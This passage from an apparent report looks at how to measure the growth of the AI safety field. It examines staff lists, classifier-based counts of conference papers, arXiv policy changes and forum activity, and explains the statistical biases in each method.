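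The same problem affects his test of an old forecast. The 2022 model predicted 484 active technical FTEs in 2025, and he counted 620, so the forecast was 22% too low (20% after the correction to 604). Better searching could account for the whole gap, even if the field had not sped up, because the organizations missing from the old list employ 143 people and the gap on the corrected figures is 120.

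McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016 in his old series and more than 100 in his new one. Another reader reasoned that if every new count finds people earlier counts missed, the present count may also be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese answered that he had added organizations and changed the staffing assumption. The changed assumption matters more here, because even the longer list gives only 33 people in 2016 if staff numbers are assumed to grow steadily. The revision is therefore poor evidence that the 2025 count is far too low.

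The artificial 21% growth rate has already led to a misleading comparison. One reader compared it with his own estimate of 30% to 40% a year for work on AI capabilities, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and suggested that safety was growing more slowly. OpenAI's figures are headcounts at two dates, while McAleese's safety series uses present staff counts for past years and therefore understates growth.

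### Organizations that closed and organizations nobody has found yet

A list compiled today tends to omit groups that no longer exist. McAleese's technical list records only three closures, all in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a university group in New York, and the technical side of MIRI. His non-technical table has no column for closures, so its total can only rise.

Leaving out closed organizations makes the field look smaller in past years than it was, and its growth look faster. Suppose a field always has 20 organizations, because four close and four open each year. If closures happen at random, 16 of today's 20 existed a year ago, about 13 two years ago and about 10 three years ago. Someone who knows only the survivors will see growth of 25% a year in a field that isn't growing. That is close to McAleese's 24%, but missing closures can't be the main reason for his result,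 because counts made in 2022 also found a much smaller field.

An analyst can find vanished groups by comparing old lists with new ones. Encultured AI, a small research company, had two researchers on McAleese's 2022 list and is missing from the 2025 list, which gives no closing date for it. Grant databases also help because they keep the names of recipients that later disappeared. Ought, which received money from the FTX Future Fund, moved most of its staff into a company called Elicit in 2023 and is on neither of McAleese's 2025 lists. *Map of AI Safety v2*, an online directory of organizations and projects, has a "graveyard" for discontinued ones.

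New organizations are also hard to find, because they may not yet have a website, a publication or a known name. The founding years above show an apparent drop from 26 new organizations in 2024 to 7 in 2025. A reader thought the curves were starting to flatten into an S-shape, but McAleese replied that it was only September and that the list lacked organizations that would open later that year. The missing months explain some of the drop, but nine months at the 2024 pace would have produced about 20. Late discovery probably explains much of the remaining difference.

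His older list suggests how large this effect can be. In 2022 he listed six technical organizations that had opened that year, but the 2025 list has 14 for 2022. If the five technical organizations found for 2025 are an equally incomplete count, the final number would be about 12. One earlier case is a weak basis for a correction, but it is enough reason to treat counts for the last year or two as provisional and leave them out of a trend test.

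The closures also produce a false plateau. When each organization's present size is applied to its earlier years, technical staff go from 605 in 2024 to 604 in 2025, because the three organizations that closed had 25 people and the new ones have 24. But one of the closures, MIRI, was a move from technical research to advocacy, and McAleese's non-technical list includes it as a new organization from 2024, with five people. An analyst should count technical and non-technical staff together before treating such a move as a loss.

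### Which organizations and people the lists include

Founding dates are often uncertain. McAleese dated DeepMind to 2012 in one list and 2010 in the other. His 2022 list included two researchers at the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, but he dated the group to 2023 in the later list. University groups are harder to date because a professor may run a laboratory for years before turning to safety. McAleese called the founding dates he gave for three such groups in the 2022 list rough guesses. For a company or a university group, the useful date is when safety work began, which may be long after the founding.

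Organizations also change their names, so a script that matches them by name could record the renamed British and American AI safety institutes as two closures and two foundings. Each organization needs a permanent identifier in the data, with its names, mergers and changes of purpose as dated notes.

McAleese and his readers disagreed most about who belongs in the count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the lists count only people at AI safety organizations, who are far fewer than the people doing AI safety work, because many academics do such work without using the label. He also said that Chinese groups were missing and that his center had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. McAleese agreed that the count was only a proxy for the field and said he might add an "other" category.

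Some entries overcount AI safety staff. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university center in Cambridge, noted that its 25 listed FTEs also cover AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter work on governing very advanced AI. McAleese's 2022 estimate for the center was four, so most of the apparent sixfold growth could come from a change of definition.

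Company teams are hard to count from outside. McAleese looked at the research agendas and publications of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and counted only full-time safety and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of how AI systems work internally). He acknowledged that this misses people who spend part of their time on safety. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people instead of 30.

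Comparing two independently made lists gives a rough idea of how many organizations are missing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) names 21 safety organizations whose papers it collected. McAleese's lists contain 15 of them but lack, for example, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations from two catches. If McAleese's lists caught 15 of 21 organizations, or 71%, and contain 108 different organizations, the total is:

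108 × 21 ÷ 15 ≈ 151

The method assumes that being on one list makes an organization no more likely to be on the other. But both lists will tend to include well-known organizations, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The missing groups are likely to be small, so adding 40% more organizations would raise the staff total by much less than 40%.

### Sources that record staff by date

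The best way to correct carried-back staff counts is to find each organization's past headcount. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many team pages. An analyst can count the safety staff on a copy from the same month each year and estimate only the missing years. If a group had 10 people in 2022 and 40 in 2025, a straight line between them gives 20 in 2023 and 30 in 2024. These are still guesses, but far better than assuming 40 in every year. Team pages often omit interns and may list former staff for months after they leave.

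American nonprofits also report their number of employees in yearly tax filings. The number includes part-time staff and people who left during the year, but not contractors. The filings appear long after the year they cover, and they don't give separate counts for university groups or company teams, which are parts of much larger institutions.

Individual job histories would solve more of the problem, because they record when people moved into safety work inside an existing organization. AI Watch, a public database that Issa Rice started in October 2017, lists people, organizations and the positions that connect them. Someone who held a position from 2019 to 2022 can be counted in each of those years and not afterward. The database includes office staff but not funders, and where possible it lists only the safety researchers at companies that build advanced AI.

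AI Watch lacks many start and end dates and omits many interns and former staff. A missing end date can make someone appear still employed after they have left, while omitting former staff makes the counts for earlier years too low. A reader of McAleese's first post also reported finding no entries for several important groups, including Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The database is more useful for tracing particular people and organizations than for estimating totals. Its code and data are in a public repository, so an analyst can check when someone added an entry and avoid mistaking a burst of data entry for a burst of hiring.

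Commercial data on jobs could cover far more people. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to identify AI development jobs in US job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. It then used employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce. An analyst could do the same for safety jobs but would also need publications or team descriptions, because someone at an AI company with a title such as "research scientist" may or may not work on safety.

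Staff estimates based on LinkedIn profiles are also very uncertain. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) gave a central estimate of 1,121 skilled machine learning researchers at 403 consulting companies with over three million employees in total, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. LinkedIn may also cover companies in some regions poorly, according to the paper. If coverage improves over time, the number of profiles will rise even where employment doesn't.

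Self-chosen labels are easier to count but harder to interpret. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. This rise supports his view that governance work grew, but some of these people probably did similar work before they adopted the tag.

### Counts for 2026

In the spring of 2026, MATS paid a contractor to map the whole field, including each organization's staff and spending, and planned to publish the results later that year. The work ran into several problems of definition. Some people held senior or advisory roles at several organizations, so adding up the names on team pages would count them more than once. It would also miss contractors, whom those pages didn't list. Many websites belonged to projects that had apparently stopped soon after launch. One training program devoted perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to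 AI, so it was unclear what share of its staff to count.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe at the companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred at most. McAleese's technical list has 90 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined, but the two figures are too loosely comparable to show how much the teams grew after 2025.

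The highest current figure is from *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. Putting that number after McAleese's 1,100 for 2025 would make the field appear to double or triple within about a year. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate for that year from 300 to 400 FTEs, and explained that the increase came from a better method rather than sudden growth in the field. It had combined three methods, which gave 196, 267 and 580 technical FTEs for the same year, so a change of method alone could nearly triple the estimate.

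## Counting AI safety papers

Papers are dated and stay on record after their authors leave the field, so counting them avoids some of the problems of staff lists. Conferences also publish full lists of accepted papers, so an analyst can calculate the share that are about AI safety as well as the number. Deciding which papers qualify is hard because no standard library category separates AI safety from other AI research. Analysts have used keywords, citation clusters and classifiers, and the choice of method affects both the size of the count and the date when it seems to start growing quickly.

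### Keywords, citation clusters and classifiers

A keyword search counts every paper whose title or abstract contains a phrase from a list. It takes little work and is easy to repeat, but many words have more than one meaning. As Silva points out, "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. The search also misses papers that use other words for the same idea. Roytburg and Miller therefore used their 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords only as a first filter on 102,329 conference papers. They then used a language model to classify the papers that matched, and 6,442 passed both steps.

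Citation clusters depend less on wording than keyword searches do. An algorithm groups papers by their citations to one another, and the analyst decides which groups concern safety. Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's map of the scientific literature in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They began with 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a random sample of abstracts. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

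This method finds papers that keyword searches would miss, but it includes or excludes whole clusters. Toner and Acharya estimated that 96% of papers were relevant in a cluster on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system fail), but only about 60% in one on people training robots. They left out the cluster containing two of the field's best-known works, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because most of its papers weren't technical.

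Clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before the study came out, and after that the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Someone repeating the count today would have to use the closest matching clusters, so the new figures wouldn't continue the old series.

A classifier labels each paper separately. To train one, ETO had CSET staff label articles by hand, then wrote simple rules for recognizing safety articles and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label many more articles and trained a model on the result. The rules drew on keywords and other clues, and ETO gives publication year as an example of such a clue. This is a problem for dating growth, because if the model has learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it will label more of them as safety articles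 even when their abstracts are no different from those of older articles.

The newer approach is to have a general language model classify each title and abstract using a definition in the prompt. The model can usually distinguish the meanings of "alignment", but the person writing the prompt still decides what counts as safety. Silva used a quick screen to narrow 69,290 papers to 3,172 possible safety papers, then a longer prompt to assess how central safety was to each. Removing the 990 in which safety was only a side note left 2,182.

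### Checking a method against hand-labeled papers

Two numbers describe how well a method works. Precision is the share of the papers it flags that really are about safety. Recall is the share of the real safety papers that it flags. Suppose a person labels 1,000 randomly chosen papers and finds 50 on safety, while a classifier flags 60 papers, including 45 of those 50:

precision = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

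recall = 45 ÷ 50 = 90%

If the classifier flags 600 papers in the whole collection, the best estimate of the true number is 600 × 0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 500.

This correction works only if precision and recall stay the same from year to year, and precision usually changes when a rare topic becomes common. The classifier in the example wrongly flagged 15 of the 950 papers on other topics, or 1.6%. The table applies the same error rates to two years with 10,000 papers each.

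| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Real safety papers | 50 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Wrongly flagged | 157 | 150 |
| Total flagged | 202 | 600 |
| Precision | 22% | 75% |

If a keyword search returns about the same number of false positives every year, its count might only triple while the real number of AI safety papers grows tenfold. Such false positives make a young field look older and slower-growing than it is. Changes in recall can have the opposite effect. A keyword list written today might find 90% of this year's safety papers but only 60% of those from ten years ago, which used other terms. The count would then overstate the growth factor over the decade by half.

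An analyst should therefore estimate precision and recall separately for early and late years. A random sample is inefficient for this, because 1,000 papers from the early year would include only about five on safety. A better method is to sample the flagged and unflagged papers separately, then weight the results by the size of each group.

In Silva's data, measured growth depends heavily on how strict the classifier is. In every year, the share of papers that passed the first screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share. Silva takes this as evidence that the screen did not create the upward trend, and both shares do rise, but at very different rates. The final share rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the screened share must have risen about fourfold, from roughly 2% to 8%.

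Few counts come with a full check. Silva's study compared its main model with a second one and found that they agreed on 98% of papers at the first stage and 85% at the second. Raw agreement can mislead when most papers get the same label, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Most papers passed the second stage, so the two models would have agreed on about 72% of them by chance. Correcting their 85% agreement for chance gives (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46, which is only moderate. One of the study's authors then settled the disagreements by hand, siding with the main model in 29 of 34 second-stage cases but only 12 of 30 first-stage ones. In the other 18 first-stage cases, the main model had kept papers it should have dropped. Because nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed,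 these figures can't be used to calculate the precision or recall of the whole count.

### ETO's broad count

ETO counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of AI research. Safety research grew 312% over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, growth of 315% and the same 2% share. On these figures, safety research seems to have grown little faster than AI research as a whole.

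However, each 2% figure covers six years, and the two periods overlap by five years, so the figures could hardly differ much. The share probably rose within each period. In ETO's data, AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, while safety research became about 4.2 times as large. If AI research became 2.5 times as large, for example, safety's share rose by about two-thirds.

Figures from different ETO editions don't form a consistent series. In one edition, ETO counted about 13,500 articles from 2018 to 2023 with authors from American organizations, 30% of the total. In a later one, it counted only 11,829 such articles for 2019 to 2024, although that period starts a year later and output was growing. ETO's data or methods must have changed between the two counts.

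### The narrow count at three conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety in the narrow sense, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It assigned 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, to the safety class.

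| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The count for 2026 is incomplete, but two conferences had already accepted more safety papers than all three did in 2025. The share of accepted papers that are about safety is easier to compare with earlier years, because it is similar at each conference.

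The count grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370. It roughly doubled from 2022 to 2023 and again from 2024 to 2025. A formal test is needed to tell whether 2024 broke from the earlier trend, and any cause must have come early enough for researchers to do the work and have it accepted.

The 25-fold rise in the share depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the classifier missed five others that year, the true rise was 16-fold. The roughly 5.5-fold increase since 2023 is more reliable because it starts from 101 papers.

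The similar jump in Silva's count is only weak confirmation, because Silva's ten conferences include these three and both classifications applied DeepSeek models to titles and abstracts, using nearly the same four classes. Even so, the two datasets differ in what the early safety papers studied. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022 in the three-conference data, while in Silva's data 56% of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding how models work. Two counts can therefore have similar totals even when they classify individual papers differently.

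### Why one share barely moves and the other rises 25-fold

Part of the difference arises because ETO's count stops in 2023. The conference share had risen less than fivefold by then, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and most of the new papers came later.

Measured growth also depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. Robustness, explainability and fairness were already established topics in 2018 and grew along with the rest of AI. If they stayed at 1.9% of AI research while narrow safety work grew from 0.1% to 1%, the narrow share would rise tenfold, but the combined share would rise only from 2.0% to 2.9%.

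Two definitions of an AI safety paper can differ widely. Silva looked up papers from Roytburg and Miller's broader classification and found 1,882 that they had labelled as safety. Silva's first-stage screen classified only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where the word refers to cautious estimates.

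ETO also divides by a much larger total. A new topic can spread quickly among researchers who publish at three selective conferences and still have little effect on AI research as a whole.

False positives probably flatten ETO's series further. If its model wrongly labeled 0.5% of AI articles as safety research, and the measured safety share was 2%, a quarter of the articles counted as safety research would be errors. ETO acknowledges that its model produces some false positives and calls its numbers estimates.

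The narrow conference share is the better measure of when machine learning researchers began studying the risks of advanced AI, while ETO's count is more useful for measuring how much research of any kind aims to make AI systems work as intended.

### Earlier studies that found a rise after 2015

The first quantitative studies of the field used broad definitions. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three literature databases for eleven topics, from AI ethics to reward hacking (when a system earns its reward without doing what people wanted). They adjusted their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant (precision), but they did not estimate what share of all relevant papers the searches found (recall).

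One count of AI safety papers showed a significant increase since 2015. Interpretability contributed the most, and there was almost no work on AI policy until 2018. But much of the literature counted had little to do with advanced AI. Fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, appeared as a keyword on 929 articles, and genetic algorithms appeared on 738.

Toner and Acharya's clusters give a similar date. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from around 2017. This timing fits two papers from 2014 and 2015 that introduced adversarial examples, so a technical discovery may have started the growth. Interpretability also grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. Reward learning, in which a system infers what people want, grew more gradually, and much of that work seemed intended to make robots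 more responsive to their users. All eight clusters together made up less than 1% of AI research.

*AI Safety for Everyone* also found increasing growth from 2016 on, but AI research in general was speeding up too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the number of papers at 13 leading conferences grew faster after 2015 in all five subfields it covered. A rise in the number of safety papers from 2015 is therefore poor evidence that the open letter or Musk's donation of that year had an effect, unless safety's share of papers also rose.

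### Who wrote the papers

For the three-conference data, a script also searched each paper's full text for links to safety organizations, training programs and funders. It looked for names from a fixed list in the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgments, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text did (16%), and another 45 had no full text available.

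The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, but unlinked papers grew from 4 to 804 and account for about 85% of the increase. The search misses roughly 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the linked share in 2026 only to about 17%. A bigger concern is that the fixed list may lack some new organizations.

This makes it unlikely that safety funders directly paid for most of the growth in conference papers. Across all years, 120 safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 acknowledge the LTFF and 8 acknowledge the Future of Life Institute. Funders could still have contributed indirectly, for example by supporting early work that outsiders later took up, or by training people who then moved to ordinary university groups.

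The growth in unlinked papers fits the capability explanation better. Chatbots gave researchers outside the safety field a new kind of system to study and a practical reason to control its behavior. Silva found that work on attacking or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (about 6 papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770). The number of papers on agent foundations, a theoretical topic close to MIRI's early work, stayed about the same, at six and then about eight, while their share fell from 18% to 0.6%.

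The organizations probably account for more than 16% of the field as a whole, because much of their work never reaches these conferences. They also publish reports, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and forum posts. Juric, Sandic and Brcic noted that MIRI had decided to keep most of its work unpublished for security reasons. A count of conference papers mainly measures how far safety has spread within machine learning, and that spread can come years after a specialist community has started to grow.

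### Changes in vocabulary, labels and writing

Several changes since 2019 could alter the count even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. The simplest is new vocabulary. A keyword list without "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules) misses many recent papers, but adding the word doesn't find more papers from earlier years. The analyst should update the list for the whole period and recheck its recall in each part.

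Relabeling is harder to detect. Once safety becomes popular, researchers may add a sentence about it to the abstract of a paper they would have written anyway. These papers can inflate the growth measured by keyword searches and by classifiers that use only titles and abstracts. Silva's second stage removes papers in which safety is a side note, but it still relies on how researchers describe their work.

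One way to test whether the growth comes from relabeling is to delete words such as "safety" and "alignment" from the abstracts and classify them again. If most of the growth disappears, relabeling may explain it. Another is to follow the same researchers over time and see whether their methods changed when their vocabulary did. Relabeling alone is unlikely to explain the growth since 2023, because many of the new papers study attacks and safeguards for chatbots that barely existed in 2019.

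AI tools create a different problem by letting each researcher write more papers. The three conferences kept accepting 20% to 30% of submissions, so more submissions lead to more accepted papers, and the count rises faster than the number of researchers.

Using the share removes this effect only if AI tools speed up every topic equally. They may help most with experiments that run entirely on a computer. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, so the number of safety papers could grow faster than the number of ethics papers without more people joining the field. Counting distinct authors each year is a useful check, although it counts someone who contributed to one paper the same as someone who works on safety full time.

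### arXiv's rule changes

Total submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal or conference, have grown too fast to track research effort. This matters because preprints are the most tempting source for a monthly series, and most AI preprints appear on arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an arXiv announcement, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. Boboris attributes part of the recent growth to AI tools and reports a sharp increase in submissions per author.

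Submissions to the AI category grew even faster, rising more than sixfold in the same two years according to Avasthi (2026). Even if safety papers had stayed at a fixed share of that category, their share of all arXiv submissions would have tripled. Analysts should therefore compare safety preprints with other AI preprints rather than with all of arXiv.

arXiv responded to the flood by tightening its rules. On October 31, 2025, it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, as 404 Media reported. The change is likely to affect AI governance more than technical safety, because governance papers more often argue for a position. Some will now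 never appear on arXiv, and others will appear months later than they would have before. A drop in governance preprints from November 2025 on could therefore come entirely from the new rule.

Since January 21, 2026, people submitting to arXiv for the first time have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas an institutional email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). This rule could distort a growth series because a growing field has many newcomers. Later that year, the news site TNW reported that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI-generated text without checking it.

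The broadest rule took effect on October 1, 2026. According to Avasthi, each submitter may make at most two submissions a month and have at most three active at a time, and rejected papers count toward the limit. The limit applies to the submitter, so a productive group can partly avoid it by having different members submit. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap, so another break may follow when arXiv changes it.

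These rules lower the count while AI tools raise it, and an analyst can't tell from the total how much each contributes. For a series that crosses October 2025, an analyst can remove review articles and position papers from the years both before and after the rule. The later restrictions are harder to correct for, but an analyst can compare safety with another computer science topic that has similar proportions of newcomers and frequent submitters. If both series fall in the same month, the rules are a more likely cause than a loss of interest in safety.

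## Using forum activity as an indicator

Data on grants, organizations and conference papers are mostly annual, but every forum post has an exact date. An analyst can therefore count posts by month or day and compare activity just before and after an event. However, these counts measure attention only in a few online communities, and scandals, new software and moderators' decisions also affect them.

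### Three overlapping forums

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning well that also hosts much of the public discussion of AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, according to the EA Forum's wiki. The Alignment Forum is a selection of LessWrong's better posts on AI. Every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post (*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, 2022), so adding the two counts would count those posts twice. The EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs, covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Some authors cross-post between it and LessWrong, so a combined count also has to remove those duplicates.

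Some of the early growth in forum activity came from conversations that moved online. LessWrong's team created the Alignment Forum because the field still depended on personal contact with a few researchers. The team says that in 2017, learning the field from public material was nearly impossible or took more than 200 hours.

### Downloading the data

LessWrong and the EA Forum use the same software, which lets anyone request data through a public interface. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how. The user chooses posts or comments, picks a "view" (a preset filter and sorting order) and lists the details to include, such as the date and the karma (the score from readers' votes). The site applies a default view if the user doesn't pick one, so two people who think they have downloaded everything may get different totals.

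A download can also be incomplete. *eaforum 260506* (2026) contains 8,913 EA Forum posts up to May 2026, but according to its description, it is a subset of the forum's full history. An analyst can check such a file against older counts of 460 posts for 2015, 285 for 2017 and 442 for 2018. Posts that authors have since deleted will be missing from any new download.

Some dates are wrong or refer to an earlier publication. The 2026 file includes posts dated 2005, years before the forum existed, and another download included one dated 1972. Counts of new accounts also need cleaning. Partway through 2019, the EA Forum had 2,806 new accounts for that year, compared with 1,176 in all of 2018. But moderators had banned 1,750 of the 2019 accounts. Without banned accounts, the totals are 1,056 for 2019 and 1,155 for 2018.

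### Activity and topics since 2014

The longest published analysis of the EA Forum covers the 106 months from September 2014 to June 2023. Activity stayed level until the end of 2018, grew faster and faster until late 2022, and then fell. The number of posts peaked in August 2022, when the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. Comments and votes peaked in November, when FTX collapsed. A yearly series would merge the two peaks, and neither had much to do with AI safety. The hours people spent on the forum also jumped when the FTX news broke, then fell to roughly their April 2022 level, according to *CEA: still doing CEA things*.

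The share of posts about AI safety is therefore more informative than total activity. It began to rise around autumn 2021, about a year before ChatGPT and in the same year that technical organizations began to multiply in McAleese's list. The analysis averaged the shares over six months, so the rise could have started a few months earlier or later. AI safety became the most common topic in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI. It remained the most common topic for the rest of the year, although posts about the EA community drew more comments.

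Yearly figures can hide such a change. *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, an earlier count, sorted posts by tag and year and found no clear recent trend, though interest in AI seemed to be rising.

By LessWrong's own metrics, the site grew roughly four- to fivefold from 2017 to 2024, or 22% to 26% a year. This growth covers all topics, and AI's share of posts rose sharply only from April 2022. In 2025 the site had 4.2 million users, almost twice as many as the year before, and about 65% more page views. Some users came because chatbots recommended the site, and the LessWrong team estimates that this brings in hundreds to thousands of people a day. At 1,000 a day, chatbots would account for at most 365,000 of the roughly two million additional users, but at several thousand a day they could account for much of the increase.

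On the EA Forum, use fell throughout 2024 and then leveled off. CEA's figures for 2025 show a flat forum in a growing community:

| People who | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Read at least 20 forum posts and wrote a post or comment | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| Clicked a link in the EA newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |

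CEA no longer updates its public dashboard of monthly figures, so analysts who want a recent monthly series have to build it from downloaded posts.

### Why a forum can shrink while the field grows

While EA Forum use was falling in 2024, Silva's narrow count of safety papers more than tripled. Someone who had only the forum data might have concluded that interest in AI safety was fading.

Much of the EA Forum's earlier activity concerned FTX and other controversies. *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), by the forum's departing manager, names drama as the biggest driver of engagement. When the controversies died down, comments fell, even if readers still cared as much about AI.

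Discussion also moves off forums as a field grows. Researchers who join companies can talk to colleagues on internal channels, and others write for journals or start newsletters. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, came out on its own website in April 2025 and drew about 5 million users that year, more than all of LessWrong. Applications to training programs can rise while forum activity falls, because applicants may have heard of AI safety at university or in the news.

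Comments are an especially poor guide to the number of people in the field. In 2018 a longtime LessWrong user observed that posts on AI alignment were getting far fewer comments than posts on decision theory once had, though many more people were probably working on alignment.

A rise in posts can also mislead, because a few people can cause it. In November 2025, LessWrong's team hosted Inkhaven, a program whose participants published something every day. *Metric-haven (quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong)* (2025) reports that posts on the site rose 57%, from 477 to 749, and attributes the increase to just 24 people, including staff and three outsiders who copied the idea. Most participants published on Substack, a newsletter platform. Without the about 212 posts that participants wrote on LessWrong that month, the increase would have been only 13%.

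Counting distinct authors each month mostly solves this problem, although some people have more than one account. For comments, the analyst should also remove automated accounts, such as the one the EA Forum uses to post summaries. Human activity is also very uneven. Brooks collected the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 and found one user who had written 1,134 comments.

Regular events and holidays affect monthly figures too. The EA Forum encourages people to publish unfinished drafts during one week each year, and activity may dip around the end-of-year holidays. An analyst should compare each month with the same month in other years, and check the forum's calendar before linking a busy week to news about AI.

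### Relaunches, front pages and karma

LessWrong moved to new software in late 2017, and the EA Forum followed in 2018. The EA Forum's long rise began right after its relaunch, so we can't tell from the series alone whether a better website or a growing movement caused it. There is some reason to doubt that the software was decisive. The forum's former manager was surprised by how little technical improvements affected engagement, and CEA stopped a later decline in 2025 while cutting the forum's staff from about five FTEs to two.

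Moving old data can also create false peaks. LessWrong's team warned readers that a spike in one of its vote charts came from a data import. The EA Forum changed its software again in 2026, so an analyst should check for sudden jumps around that date.

Changes to the front page can alter which topics people discuss. In early 2023 the EA Forum moved posts about the community off its front page because they were attracting so much debate. AI safety became the leading topic around the same time, so some of its gain in share may have come from the decline of community posts. An analyst can test this by leaving community posts out of the total in every month. LessWrong's staff responded to the surge in AI posts by making posts on rationality more prominent, which may have limited AI's later share.

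Analysts often set a minimum karma to exclude posts that few readers valued. But after its relaunch, LessWrong gave votes more weight on average, so a post could reach the same karma with fewer votes. A fixed minimum would then admit more posts and make the forum seem to grow. Competition for readers can have the opposite effect by lowering the karma of each post. During Inkhaven, the median karma of posts by nonparticipants fell from 16 to 13.

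The minimum karma for counting a post affects AI's share of the total. In LessWrong's 2022 data, that share was higher when the LessWrong team counted only posts with more karma. A better rule is to take the same fraction of posts each month, such as the top quarter by karma, and calculate the AI share among them.

### How extra tags create a trend

Most topic counts rely on tags, the labels that authors and other users attach to posts. Users tagged many old posts long after publication and left others untagged, so the measured share of AI posts in the early years may be too low. The average number of tags per post on the EA Forum also rose from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023.

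Suppose a forum has 100 posts a month, of which 10 are mainly about AI safety and another 20 discuss it briefly. When people use few tags, they label all 10 of the posts mainly about AI safety but only 2 of the 20 that discuss it briefly. When they use more tags, they also label 12 of those 20.

| | Few tags per post | Many tags per post |
|---|---|---|
| Posts mainly about AI safety that have the tag | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
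| Posts briefly about AI safety that have the tag | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Share of all posts with the tag | 12% | 22% |
| Tags on all posts together | 160 | 390 |
| AI safety's share of all tags | 7.5% | 5.6% |

The share of posts tagged "AI safety" nearly doubles, even though people are writing about the same things. Dividing by the number of tags creates a false decline instead.

Extra tags are unlikely to explain the whole rise in AI safety on the EA Forum, because they should have raised other topics too. Animal welfare became slightly less prominent after 2020, while AI safety became the most prominent topic. Extra tags could still make the rise look larger or change when it appears to start.

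One tag can also replace another. The EA Forum's "AI risk" tag was most popular in mid-2022, and then "AI safety" replaced it. An analyst who counts only "AI safety" posts will date the growth in interest too late. Combining the two tags and counting each post once solves this.

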